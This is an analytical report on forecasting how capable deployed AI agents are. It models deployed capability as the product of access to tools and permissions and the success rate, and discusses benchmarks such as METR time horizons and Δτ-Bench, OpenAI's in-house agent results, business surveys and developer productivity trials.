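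A common remedy is to hide most tools and let the agent search for the ones it needs. In their adjustable harness, Wang and colleagues compared this with listing every tool directly. The tools were the same in both setups, but when searching, the agent had to call any tool it found through a general calling function. Models often tried to call the tool by its own name, and the harness rejected the call. This happened to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in 95 of 96 runs on the clinical calculations, where its score stayed the same but it used three times as many tokens. On the history searches, its accuracy fell by 14 points.

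The problem also occurs in ordinary products. Turning off tool search in Hermes, one of the five harnesses in the main experiment, raised the same model's success rate on 12 website tasks from 17% to 50%. Wang and colleagues recommend letting the agent call a tool directly after finding it, as Claude Code does.

*Δτ-Bench* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when an agent's tools keep changing. The benchmark has 1,588 tasks in 42 areas of service, with a language model playing the customer. Between each of its six versions, the researchers rename, split, merge or retire some tools. Every function remains available in some form, but the agent has to find the right tools.

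Even so, the best result was 42.3%, from GPT-5.5 in Codex. Without Codex, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 31.7%. To find out why agents failed, Qiao and colleagues gave another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, progressively better selections of tools:

1. The ordinary search over all tools.
2. Only tools from the right area of service.
3. Only tools that the task had used in some version, including outdated ones.
4. Only relevant tools from the current version.
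5. The same tools plus the correct order in which to use them.

Success rose at each step up to the fourth, then stopped rising. Irrelevant and outdated tools had therefore caused some of the model's failures, while not knowing the right order had caused few. The model still failed often with the ideal selection, so finding tools was only part of the difficulty.

Experience with old tools didn't reliably help with new ones. Qiao and colleagues tried four methods that let an agent write reusable instructions from past tasks. All four improved success in the first version, but in the third and fifth versions, the agent did worse with one of them, AutoSkill, than with no saved instructions. A company that replaces its tools may therefore see its agents' success rate fall for a while, even if it doesn't remove any of their access.

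### A formula in which extra tools can do harm

These experiments contradict the assumption that connecting more tools can only raise deployed capability. A simple correction is to let both the access rate and the success rate depend on the number of tools, n, that the agent has to choose from:

D = a(n) × p(n)

More tools raise D only if the proportional gain in access is larger than the proportional loss in success. Suppose an agent has access to what it needs in 50% of cases and succeeds in 80% of those, so D is 40%. New servers raise its access to 55%. If the success rate stays at 80%, D rises to 44%. If the longer list of tools lowers the success rate to 72.7%, D stays at about 40%.

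The loss can easily outweigh the gain because it affects more tasks. A new server for booking travel helps only with travel, but its tools may distract the agent during other tasks. Connecting servers that few tasks need is therefore most likely to lower D.

If the agent searches for tools instead of seeing them all, the formula needs a further factor, f, the chance that it finds the tools a task requires:

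D = a × f × p

In Δτ-Bench, GPT-5.5 in Codex found 90% of the relevant tools. If a task needs four tools and the agent finds each one independently with that probability, it finds all four 66% of the time (0.9⁴). The share of tasks it completes could be higher, because an agent can sometimes finish a task another way.

Better models may reduce this penalty, and Microsoft expects each generation to cope better with large sets of tools. The evidence from Δτ-Bench is mixed. Agents found between 70% (GPT-oss-120B) and 90% (GPT-5.5 in Codex) of the relevant tools, but only 18% to 20% of the tools each model retrieved were relevant.

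A new permission can raise the access rate without giving an agent more tools to search through. For example, an agent whose email tool can only save drafts might be allowed to send them. Forecasters should therefore count new permissions separately from new tools, which do add to what the agent has to search through.

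## Why trends from fixed tests can overstate or understate deployed capability

A fixed test environment gives the agent every tool and permission that its tasks require. In the product formula, this sets the access rate, a, to 1, so the test measures only the success rate, p. Deployed agents often lack access, and their tasks are usually messier than those in a test. To allow for both, let q be the success rate on real tasks, with full access, divided by the success rate on test tasks of the same length. Deployed capability is then

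D = a × q × p

where p is the test score. If agents have access in 50% of cases and q is 0.6, a test score of 80% corresponds to a deployed capability of 24%.

### Errors of level and errors of growth

A forecast can start from the wrong level of D and still predict its growth rate correctly. For small changes, the proportional growth rate of D is the sum of the proportional growth rates of a, q and p. If a and q stay constant, even at low values, D grows at the same proportional rate as the test score, p.

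Suppose a test score rises from 40% to 60% in a year, which is growth of 50%, and q is 1.

| Access rate over the year | D at the start | D at the end | Growth in D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 40% | 16% | 24% | +50% |
| Rises from 20% to 40% | 8% | 24% | +200% |
| Falls from 60% to 30% | 24% | 18% | −25% |

When access is constant, the test overstates the level of D and its gain in percentage points (20 for the test score and 8 for D), but it gives the right proportional growth. The test understates growth when access rises and overstates it when access falls. In the falling case here, D drops even though the models improve. Access could fall because a company withdraws permissions after an accident, or because more cautious companies start using agents and bring down the average.

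Errors about competence tend to shrink over time, but errors about access may persist. Suppose agents find a real task as hard as a test task 20 times as long. Their success on real tasks then lags behind their success on tests by 4.3 doublings of the time horizon (log₂ 20), or about 16 months at the latest reported rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, but it eventually catches up. If access stays at 40%, however, D cannot exceed 40%, no matter how good the models become. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether an objection to a test concerns access or competence.

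### Missing context and permissions

In 2025, the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. Most emails take less time than that to write, and language models could already write them well. In an article that year, Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, asked why people still wrote their own emails. The article goes through four kinds of email its author had received and lists what would have stopped an AI from dealing with each one.

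Five of the six obstacles on the list were missing information. To answer an email about a job, the AI would have needed to know whether the author wanted the job and when he was free. Following up on a project required knowing what the two people had said when they last talked, and advising someone interested in similar research required knowing how Epoch AI works internally. Only the sixth, a lack of the expertise needed to give feedback on a piece of work, concerned competence.

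Better models help with the sixth obstacle but not much with the other five, and integrations solve only some of those five. A calendar connection would show when the author is free. But a conversation in a corridor produces no data unless someone records it, and Epoch AI notes that routine recording would raise problems of security, privacy and social norms. There may also be no written record of whether he wants the job. The access rate for email could therefore stay well below 100% even if a company installed every available connector.

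METR's tasks require no earlier context, so agents that lack it are at no disadvantage to the people METR times. In an office, an employee can use what they remember from last week's conversation, which the agent doesn't remember.

Splitting work into smaller pieces doesn't remove the need for context. As Epoch AI notes, any large job consists of steps that take about a second. But an AI that could do every one-second task couldn't run the whole economy on that ability alone, because each step depends on what came before, and someone has to supply that information.

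### Tasks that are cleaner than real work

Kwa and colleagues listed five ways in which their tasks differ from real ones. In their tasks, a program scores the result, and the agent doesn't have to coordinate or compete with other agents. The agent rarely has to use a limited resource efficiently, and a single mistake seldom ruins the whole attempt. The environment mostly stays the same until the agent changes it. All five differences concern competence, because an agent with every permission would still face these difficulties in real work.

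The same study rated all but the shortest tasks on 16 such "messiness" factors. No model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that this should have been the main result, because those tasks best represent what software engineers do. But the figure is from early 2025, so it doesn't show how current models would do.

Automatic scoring can also overstate the quality of an agent's work. For example, a change to a program might pass every automatic check but be so badly organised that the program's maintainers would reject it. In follow-up work, METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole. If 80% of an agent's changes pass the checks and maintainers accept half of those, the useful success rate is 40% and q is 0.5.

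If maintainers always accepted half, the test would overstate the level of performance but not its growth. But AI companies train models on tasks that a program can check. If models improve faster on these tasks than on other work, q falls and the test overstates growth too. In a January 2026 METR note on the limitations of time horizons, one of the main researchers behind the original study points out that any automatically scored task can also serve as a training exercise. To avoid overestimating real performance, METR would therefore have to build more realistic exercises than the AI companies build for themselves, which is hard.

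The models' poor results on METR's judgment tasks of November 2026 are evidence of a low q. We can't yet tell whether q is rising or falling, because that requires results on the same tasks from several generations of models. Newsroom America reports that, for MIT Technology Review, the central question about METR's results is how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to work where success is harder to measure.

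### Higher standards of reliability

A 50% success rate is too low for most delegated work. Epoch AI calculated that the one-hour horizon of early 2025 would shrink to about 15 minutes at an 80% success rate. Going from 50% to 80% multiplies the odds of success by four, and here it also divided the task length by four. A 99% success rate means odds of 99 to 1, so by the same pattern the task would have to be about 100 times shorter than an hour, or less than a minute.

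For a model with a 40-hour horizon, the formula with a slope of 0.6 gives a 99% horizon of about 12 minutes. With the shallower slope of 0.41, fitted to Claude Opus 4.6 alone, it gives about one minute, so reliability at that level is very uncertain. METR estimates in its note that measuring it would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, and almost none of those tasks could be faulty. If 2% were impossible because of test errors, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

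Epoch AI concludes that its argument about reliability holds despite the objection that people aren't 99% reliable either. The people METR hired for its tests succeeded at only about half of the tasks that took an hour, but many of their failures had causes that don't apply to AI models, such as boredom, interruptions or a payment scheme that rewarded giving up early.

The required success rate is a choice about what to count, and it doesn't affect access or messiness. It probably doesn't much affect how fast the time horizon grows either, because METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend to those at 50% and 80%.

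METR's note warns against assuming that a longer time horizon saves a proportional amount of labour. If the horizon doubles and a person has to step in half as often, the labour needed may fall by less than half, because the remaining failures are likely to be more complicated and take longer to fix.

### Horizons for other kinds of work

Time horizons depend heavily on the type of work. In an extreme example that Epoch AI credits to the economist Tamay Besiroglu, a time horizon based on chess would have shown computers doing tasks of hours or days in the early 1990s. Software is only a small part of the economy, and by some measures even all the tasks people can do remotely make up just 35% of US tasks.

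METR chose software partly because it sees the most serious risks there and partly because a program can check the results. David Rein, who co-wrote the study, said in AXRP's 2025 podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that another reason is that AI developers concentrate on software, so METR measures something close to what they are trying to improve. Rein accepted that this overstates what models can do elsewhere, but he argued that if the developers' methods are general, ordinary commercial pressure may be enough to extend them to other work.

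METR's 2025 follow-up found that horizons for mathematics were fairly close to those for software. Horizons for visual computer use, in which the model looks at the screen and operates the mouse and keyboard, were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models had trouble seeing what was on the screen. Horizons in the other domains grew exponentially at similar rates, so the software trend overstated how long those horizons were much more than how fast they grew.

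At 3.6 months per doubling, a 40-fold gap is a delay of about 19 months, and a 100-fold gap about 24 months. If the gap had stayed the same, a model with a 40-hour horizon on software tasks would now have a horizon of 24 to 60 minutes on computer-use tasks.

The gap between AI and people on computer tasks has probably narrowed. In 2025, Epoch AI put the best AI score on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, at 42.5% and expected scores above 85% by the end of that year. People scored about 73%, with a median time of under two minutes. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said that the model could do anything a person can do on a computer. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes the company's videos, in which the model formats legal documents, navigates the Texas motor vehicle department's website and builds a 3D model of a car's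 transmission. OpenAI chose these demonstrations, so they don't provide a success rate, but they show the model doing much more than the systems of early 2025 could.

Among the areas where agents are weak, computer use matters most to deployed capability because a browser can replace many separate integrations. Better computer use therefore gives agents access to more tasks and also raises their success rate. If computer use is catching up with software tasks, as seems likely, the trend on software tasks now understates how fast computer use is improving.

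Time horizons may not suit some kinds of work at all. On SWE-Lancer, a collection of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price did not correlate with a model's chance of success, even though price should roughly reflect how many hours an engineer needs. METR's note leaves this unexplained.

### Witkin's case against the METR graph

Witkin's criticism goes further than Epoch AI's. He argues that METR's figures for how long tasks take humans are so unreliable that neither the level nor the growth of the time horizon means much, and concludes that no correction can fix the graph.

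Most of the original tasks came from the HCAST set, for which METR recruited 140 people, mainly through its staff's professional contacts. The time horizon study used 286 successful attempts at 97 of these tasks, about three per task. METR paid participants $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses for success and speed. Only the fastest person on a task received the speed bonus, so Witkin thinks most participants earned more by working slowly. Participants also lacked the context, and sometimes the expertise, that an employee would have, as the much faster times of METR's own maintainers show.

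Witkin also suspects that some models were trained on the answers. About 34% of HCAST tasks have public solutions. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 groups of similar tasks that METR used. Of those 35, 11 had public solutions and another 10 had public tasks but no public solutions.

These objections mainly concern the horizon's length rather than its growth rate, because an error that lengthens every human time by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. Witkin replies that the errors aren't uniform. A specialist might take a tenth of the recorded time on a long task but save hardly any on a very short one. Correcting the times would then shorten the long tasks more than the short ones, and the horizon would grow more slowly.

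In its note, METR answers criticisms of this kind without naming Witkin. It concedes that top engineers would be faster than its participants and that other reasonable ways of calculating the human times could shift horizons by more than 25%. But it argues that even errors that grow with task length would have little effect on the doubling time, because the tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000.

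A rough calculation shows that this defence works better for the long-run trend than for recent years. From GPT-2 to o3, the horizon rose from 2 seconds to 110 minutes, or 11.7 doublings. If the times for tasks at the upper end are ten times too long and those for the shortest tasks are right, the correction removes 3.3 doublings and lengthens the doubling time from about seven months to nine and a half. The growth from 5 minutes to 5 hours is only 5.9 doublings. If the same tenfold error built up over that range, 2.6 doublings would remain, and the doubling time would more than double.

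According to the note, METR's Tom Cunningham is similarly concerned that a systematic error in the estimated times for long tasks could have led METR to misjudge how much growth sped up in 2025.

Some of Witkin's evidence, however, suggests that the measured trend understates how fast the horizon is growing. METR watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This overhead adds proportionally more time to short tasks than to long ones. Removing it would increase the ratio between long and short task times, so the measured horizon would grow faster.

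Later work also answers part of Witkin's statistical complaint. He is right that METR's confidence intervals treat the human times as exact, and he expected the intervals for those times to be enormous. When ErnestScribbler included this uncertainty, the confidence intervals for the models' horizons widened by only 14%. Leaving out public tasks cut the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%, which is less than one doubling.

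Witkin's criticism is therefore a good reason not to treat a 12-hour horizon as 12 hours of an experienced employee's work. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that horizons have grown exponentially since 2019. The recent acceleration is less certain than the long-run trend because it depends on fewer doublings and on the tasks whose human completion times are least reliable.

### Results from agents in use

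*OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI finish 46% of the research tasks staff give them that would take a person two to four hours. With a 40-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, the test formula predicts a success rate of about 91% for these tasks, so the deployed agents succeed about half as often as the test trend suggests.

Some of this gap may come from agents lacking access to systems they need, but probably less than at most companies, since OpenAI's researchers control many of those systems. Messier tasks are a more likely cause. Researchers may also delegate impossible tasks, such as getting good results from an idea that turns out to be wrong, while test designers try to leave such tasks out.

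In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with in-house data. He calculates that at an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as the one inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. For the leading models of September 2026, he puts the extrapolated 80% horizon at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times his central estimate of about 12 minutes for OpenAI.

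The factor of 133 is probably too high, because it relies on a figure of 26.7 hours that nobody measured. Naam took that figure from an extrapolation based on the ECI, an index that combines results from many benchmarks. METR's 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was about 70 minutes. To reach 26.7 hours by September, the horizon would have had to double about every six weeks, which is faster than any rate METR has reported.

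The in-house figures still leave a large gap between test results and performance in use. If an 80% horizon of 12 minutes and a 46% success rate on tasks of about three hours describe the same agents, the log-odds of success fall by about 0.4 each time task length doubles, and the 50% horizon is a little over two hours. The tests gave a 50% horizon of 40 hours, nearly 20 times as long. At the latest reported growth rate, agents in use at OpenAI would be about 15 months behind the test results.

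OpenAI has also said that its agents can do much longer tasks. *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The two statements are compatible because, with the slope and horizon above, agents would complete about 20% of tasks that take a person 24 working hours.

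Naam argues that the tests overstate growth as well as level, because OpenAI's in-house horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts predicted. The argument has two weaknesses. Four months is about one doubling at METR's recent rate, so a small error in the June or October horizon can change the measured growth rate a lot. OpenAI also reports that its researchers were giving agents increasingly complex work over the year. If a three-hour task in October was harder than a three-hour task in June, a flat success rate could hide real progress. To find out, OpenAI would have to give the new agents a sample of the June tasks.

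### Help from people

Agents in METR's tests work alone, whereas people who use agents can correct them and answer their questions. At OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, according to Fortune (2026). Many of these tasks would have failed in a test without a human partner. For instance, if agents finish 60% of such tasks with help available and half of those successes depend on it, the same agents would score about 30% alone.

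Whether the test understates deployed capability here depends on what the forecaster wants to predict. The higher figure is right for a company whose staff are available to help, and the lower one for a company that wants to leave agents running overnight. The 46% success rate at OpenAI may also include tasks completed with help, in which case the gap between tests and unaided work is even larger than it appears.

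Help can also make up for missing access. An agent that doesn't know whether its user wants a job can ask, and one that lacks a file can request it. In the formula for substitution, this raises r, the chance that an agent without access finds another way to do the task. METR's tests don't cover such exchanges. According to the note on limitations, if an AI had a three-year horizon, it would be unclear whether it could do a three-year project alone or only with the feedback a manager normally gives.

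The length of time that agents run unattended in deployment differs from a time horizon, and it can increase without any change in the model. An administrator may stop requiring approval for each step, users may learn to set larger tasks, or a new harness may handle long conversations better. A run may also be long because the agent is slow or stuck. Longer runs between model releases are therefore evidence of higher deployed capability only if the share of tasks completed does not fall.

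### Tools and abilities outside the test

A fixed test can miss gains that agents make after a model's release. If a company connects its agents to a new database in June, they can do more in July, but their model's score on a test from May stays the same. Better harnesses and prompts also let the same model do more. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, did far better on CORE-Bench after researchers moved it to Claude Code. If every model gains by the same factor after its release, the test trend understates capability but still shows the correct growth rate. If later models gain more than earlier ones, because harnesses and tools are improving faster, the trend understates the growth rate too.

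Forecasters can be even more surprised when no test gives a model the tools it needs to show an ability. METR's software tasks, for instance, don't include robots. Williams describes how, the week after GPT-6 Astra was released, OpenAI employee Thijs Simonian connected it to a cheap robot arm, gave it some paintbrushes and asked it to copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. By the fifth attempt, the painting was remarkably good. The model could presumably have done this on the day of its release, but nobody had yet connected it to a robot arm.

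Two months later, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reported results from a larger test. Language models in coding harnesses controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera, in ten household and industrial tasks. For each task, a model had five practice episodes, from which it could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

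GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. GPT-6.2 Astra made no mistakes when it played melodies on a toy piano, added numbers on an abacus or fitted parts onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got only five dishes into the rack, and none of them ended an episode with any laundry in the washing machine. A forecaster couldn't have predicted these mixed results from a time horizon on software tasks.

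General-purpose language models now also rank first and second in the robot-control index described in Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. Across the five benchmarks Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, and then to 43% in three months.

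Most of that jump probably reflects better models, since nine of the ten highest-ranked systems came out in those three months. The robot arm is clearer evidence of an ability that tests had missed, because the model was already in use when someone connected it to the arm. To tell the two causes apart, researchers would have to run older language models on the new robot tests. If the older models also did well, the ability existed before anyone measured it.

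These results add little to deployed capability for now, because few organisations have a humanoid robot and fewer let a language model control one. In the product formula, p is already substantial for some of these tasks, but a is close to zero. Deployed capability could therefore rise quickly without a new model, once companies buy the robots and connect them to language models.

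## The data on integration and use that forecasts lack

Benchmarks supply estimates of the success rate in the product formula. The access rate has no comparable source. To produce one for a given task, someone would need six kinds of data:

- The systems that the task touches, since one missing connection can stop the whole task.
- The share of organisations whose agents can read from each system, and the share whose agents can also write to it. These have to come from the same organisations, because separate averages don't show how many have every connection at once.
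- The operations that each connection exposes. The median official MCP server covers only 19% of its company's API, so "connected to the accounting system" might mean that the agent can look up a bill but not enter one.
- The actions that a person has to approve, and how long approval takes.
- How often calls to each system fail, and how often the agent recovers.
- The date of every observation, so that a forecaster can calculate a trend.

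### Paying one invoice

Suppose a small manufacturer receives an invoice for a steel delivery and wants an agent to handle it. The work involves four systems.

| Step | What the agent has to do | What someone would have to record |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Find the invoice and open the attachment | Whether the agent can read that mailbox and its attachments; how many invoices arrive some other way, such as by post |
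| Accounts | Check the invoice against the order and the delivery note, then enter a bill | Whether it can read orders and deliveries; whether it can create a bill or correct a supplier's details |
| Approval | Send the bill to the right manager and act on the answer | The amount above which a person must approve; the waiting time; how often the manager changes or rejects the bill |
| Bank | Prepare the payment and release it | Whether it can view the account, prepare a payment or release one; any limit on the amount; whether the payment matches the bill |

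The tools for most of this exist. Stein lists PayPal and Stripe among the companies that publish official MCP servers. Nobody outside the manufacturer can see whether its finance director has let an agent use one.

The access rate also depends on where the task ends. In a hypothetical group of 100 firms with agents, 80 let the agent read the invoice mailbox, 50 let it read the accounts, 30 let it enter bills and 5 let it release payments. The access rate is at most 5% if the task is to pay the supplier, but could be as high as 30% if the task is to have a correct bill ready for a manager. The 5% may well stay low, because many firms guard against fraud by not letting even an employee who enters a bill release the payment.

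Approval can slow an agent down a great deal without stopping it. In *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions at Anthropic waiting for a person. A record marked only "approval required" doesn't distinguish a firm where the manager answers in a minute from one where bills wait until Friday for approval.

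Failed calls add up in the same way as missing permissions. If the invoice takes 12 calls and each works 98% of the time, all 12 work in 78% of cases (0.98¹²). Most agents can retry a failed call, so the useful figure is the share of failures they can't get past, such as those caused by an expired login.

### Records of downloads and calls

Package downloads give a long public time series, but they count installations, not calls. Stein's example of a typical download is a programmer adding a server to a coding agent on a new virtual machine. Someone who sets up a new machine every morning may add to the count every day, while a company that keeps its own copy of a package may add to it once. Official servers account for 45 million of the 78 million downloads in the data, so businesses' own tools are popular by this measure.

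AI companies can see the tool calls made through their APIs. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 such calls from customers' software. Claude classified 80% as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval step. It classified 73% as having some human involvement and only 0.8% as irreversible. The 73% is probably too high, because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

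These are shares of calls, so a programming job with 200 file edits counts 200 times, while an invoice that takes 12 calls counts 12 times. Anthropic has no reliable way to link the calls of a customer's agent into one session, so it can't tell whether the agent that read an invoice went on to pay it. It also can't tell whether the financial trades that Claude orders go through.

Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code. Of the times Claude stopped to consult the user, 12% were because it lacked credentials or access, and 11% were because it needed approval. This is rare direct evidence of agents running into the limits of their access, but it doesn't measure how often agents have the access they need. The percentages are shares of stops, and many tasks have no stops. They also leave out tasks that users never attempted because the agent obviously lacked access.

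Claude Code's records also show that permissions change while the model stays the same. New users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they seem to have moved from approving actions in advance to supervising the agent as it works. A forecaster who recorded only approvals would overestimate how much oversight had fallen.

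An agent's autonomy depends on the product as well as the user. In its June 2026 Economic Index, Anthropic rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher than the chat and office products, and about two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more of the same kind of task. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of conversation in the chat and office products but a single prompt in Claude Code. The gap was still 0.26 points when all the products ran on Anthropic's Sonnet models.

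Each source of usage data covers a different mix of work. According to a comparison by Stein, office and administrative jobs, which include most invoice processing, made up 15% of Claude API use in November 2025, 5% of queries to Perplexity's browser agent, 3% of the text processed through the model marketplace OpenRouter, and 1% of MCP server downloads. The sources use different units and sort tasks differently, so a forecaster can't average these figures or treat any of them as the share for all agents.

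Usage records also don't show why a task is missing from them. Anthropic has compared the tasks people bring to Claude with an outside estimate of the tasks language models could in theory help with. For office and administrative occupations, the estimate is 90% of tasks, and observed use is much lower. Missing permissions are only one possible reason for the gap, and each reason implies a different forecast.

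### Surveys of builders and businesses

People who build agents know which permissions those agents have. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed 306 builders between July and October 2025 and focused on the 86 whose systems were in production or on trial. They also interviewed 20 teams.

Most of the systems had little autonomy. Of the 60 respondents who answered the question, 68% said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 interviews, the team had set the sequence of tasks in advance. One team's agents for handling outages could write bug reports but not change the live system. Another team gave its agent the same permissions as whichever employee was using it. Five teams said that old systems, with their security and compliance rules, had limited what the agent could do or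 where they could use it.

That last finding comes closest to measuring missing access. It shows that the problem is real but doesn't give an access rate. Pan and colleagues found respondents through Berkeley events, online courses and professional networks, and they warn against treating their results as fixed estimates of how common a practice is. Even with a random sample of 60, the 68% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The study also covers only systems that reached at least a trial, so its 86 systems would not include, for example, an invoice agent that a firm dropped before then because the bank refused it access.

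The results are also a year old, and the models the teams named (Claude Opus 4.1, for instance) have had several successors. Forecasters would want to know whether builders have loosened the limits since then, but they can't learn that from a single survey.

Business surveys have much better samples. The US Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to 200,000 firms every two weeks, and each firm answers every twelve weeks (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). In the results published on 22 October 2026, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49.

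Estimates of the national rate of business AI use depend heavily on who collects the data and how. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* tracks the Census Bureau's main figure, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports on more detailed questions that the Bureau added for a few months. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* uses the company's own data on what businesses pay for. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, reports on a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia.

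| What the figure counts | Share using AI |
|---|---|
| US firms, November 2025 to January 2026 (*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*) | 18% |
| The same firms, weighted by number of employees | 32% |
| US firms, 21 September to 4 October 2026 (Kent Applied) | 24.6% |
| Businesses that pay for AI (Ramp) | 46.6% |
| Firms in four countries, early 2026 (Yotzov and colleagues) | 69% |

Rewording a survey question can break a data series. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services", then it began asking about use in any business function. Ramp points out that the old wording left out finance, sales and customer service, where firms use AI heavily. Willison's chart leaves a gap at the change and marks the two halves as not comparable. A forecaster who joined them would mistake the effect of the new wording for a jump in adoption.

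All of these surveys measure the use of AI in general. A firm counts as a user whether one employee asks a chatbot to improve a letter or an agent pays every supplier. The extra Census questions also covered where in the firm people use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions. That roughly limits how widely agents can have spread within most firms, but it doesn't show what those agents are allowed to read or change.

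The Census survey also asks firms what they plan to do in the next six months, and that question would be worth copying. At the start of 2025, about 9% planned to use AI, and the actual rate at the end of June was in line with that, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). This is only one success, but a firm that intends to connect its agents to the bank usually has to get approval and set up accounts first, so its plans may be a better guide than an extrapolated trend.

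### Outcomes to check a forecast against

Checking a forecast of deployed capability also requires a measured result. For the invoice, success means the right supplier received the right amount, and only once. The evidence is in a bank statement and the supplier's books, and a mistake may take weeks to surface. Pan and colleagues describe the same problem with AI agents for insurance, whose builders learn of errors only through financial losses or delays for patients. Three quarters of the teams they interviewed had no set of test cases with known answers.

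Broad economic results are too indirect to supply the missing data on integration and use. Nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported no effect of AI on productivity or employment at their firm over the previous three years. This could mean that agents can do very little, or that they are capable but few people use them.

A randomised trial can give a cleaner measurement, and METR has run two with experienced open-source programmers. Each programmer listed tasks from their own projects. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI, then compared how long the tasks took with and without it. In the first trial, from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

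METR began the second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. This time the returning programmers were 18% faster with AI and the new ones 4% faster, but both confidence intervals included no effect. METR (2026) announced in February that the data were unreliable.

The main reason was that programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who did, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would otherwise take 20. Another completed none of the tasks for which METR had prohibited AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier.

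Withholding tasks from a trial can greatly change its result. Suppose a programmer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them but makes no difference to the rest. Using AI on all ten would save 5 hours out of 20, or 25%. If the programmer submits only the five tasks where AI doesn't help, the trial finds no saving, even though it randomised those tasks correctly.

Programmers who ran several agents at once caused a separate problem, because the trial depended on the time spent on each task. If a programmer starts agents on two tasks and both finish an hour later, recording an hour for each counts two hours for work that took one. Splitting the hour requires the programmer to remember how much attention each task got, which some told METR was hard.

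METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its data show, but can't say by how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to account for the missing tasks and programmers, which raised the estimated overall speedup from 6% to 20%. Its assumptions deliberately favour large speedups, so the 20% mostly shows how much selection could have distorted the result.

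Surveys are easier to run, but their answers are hard to trust. In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. The first figure is for the same spring in which METR's trial measured a slowdown, though the results don't directly contradict each other because value differs from speed and the two groups were different. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier gap between how fast programmers thought they worked and their measured speed.

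Even a perfect trial of this kind would measure how much AI speeds people up, which isn't the same as deployed capability. Of the alternatives METR is considering, experiments with fixed tasks come closest to what a forecast needs, because participants can't choose which tasks to submit. METR could instead assign each programmer to work entirely with or entirely without AI, but that would drive away even more of the programmers who depend on AI.

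### A minimum dataset

The smallest dataset that would fill these gaps is a fixed panel: the same tasks in the same organisations, observed again every few months. Researchers would choose perhaps 20 common office tasks, such as paying an invoice, and a random sample of organisations. In each round they would draw a few recent cases of each task from the organisation's own records, including cases that nobody gave to an agent. For each case they would record:

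1. the date, and the versions of the model, the harness and the tools;
2. every system the case required, and whether the agent could read from it, write to it, or write only with approval;
3. whether anyone gave the case to an agent, how many of its calls failed, and how much time people spent helping or waiting;
4. whether the result was right, according to the bank statement or another record outside the agent.

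This still leaves a hole, because nobody can observe how well an agent would have done a case that it had no access to. To find out, researchers could copy the case into a sandbox with every tool and permission supplied, and run the organisation's agent there. Each case then gets two separate marks, one for access and one for success with full access. A hundred invoices might come out like this:

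| | Succeeds with full access | Fails with full access |
|---|---|---|
| Has access at work | 36 | 4 |
| Lacks access at work | 39 | 21 |

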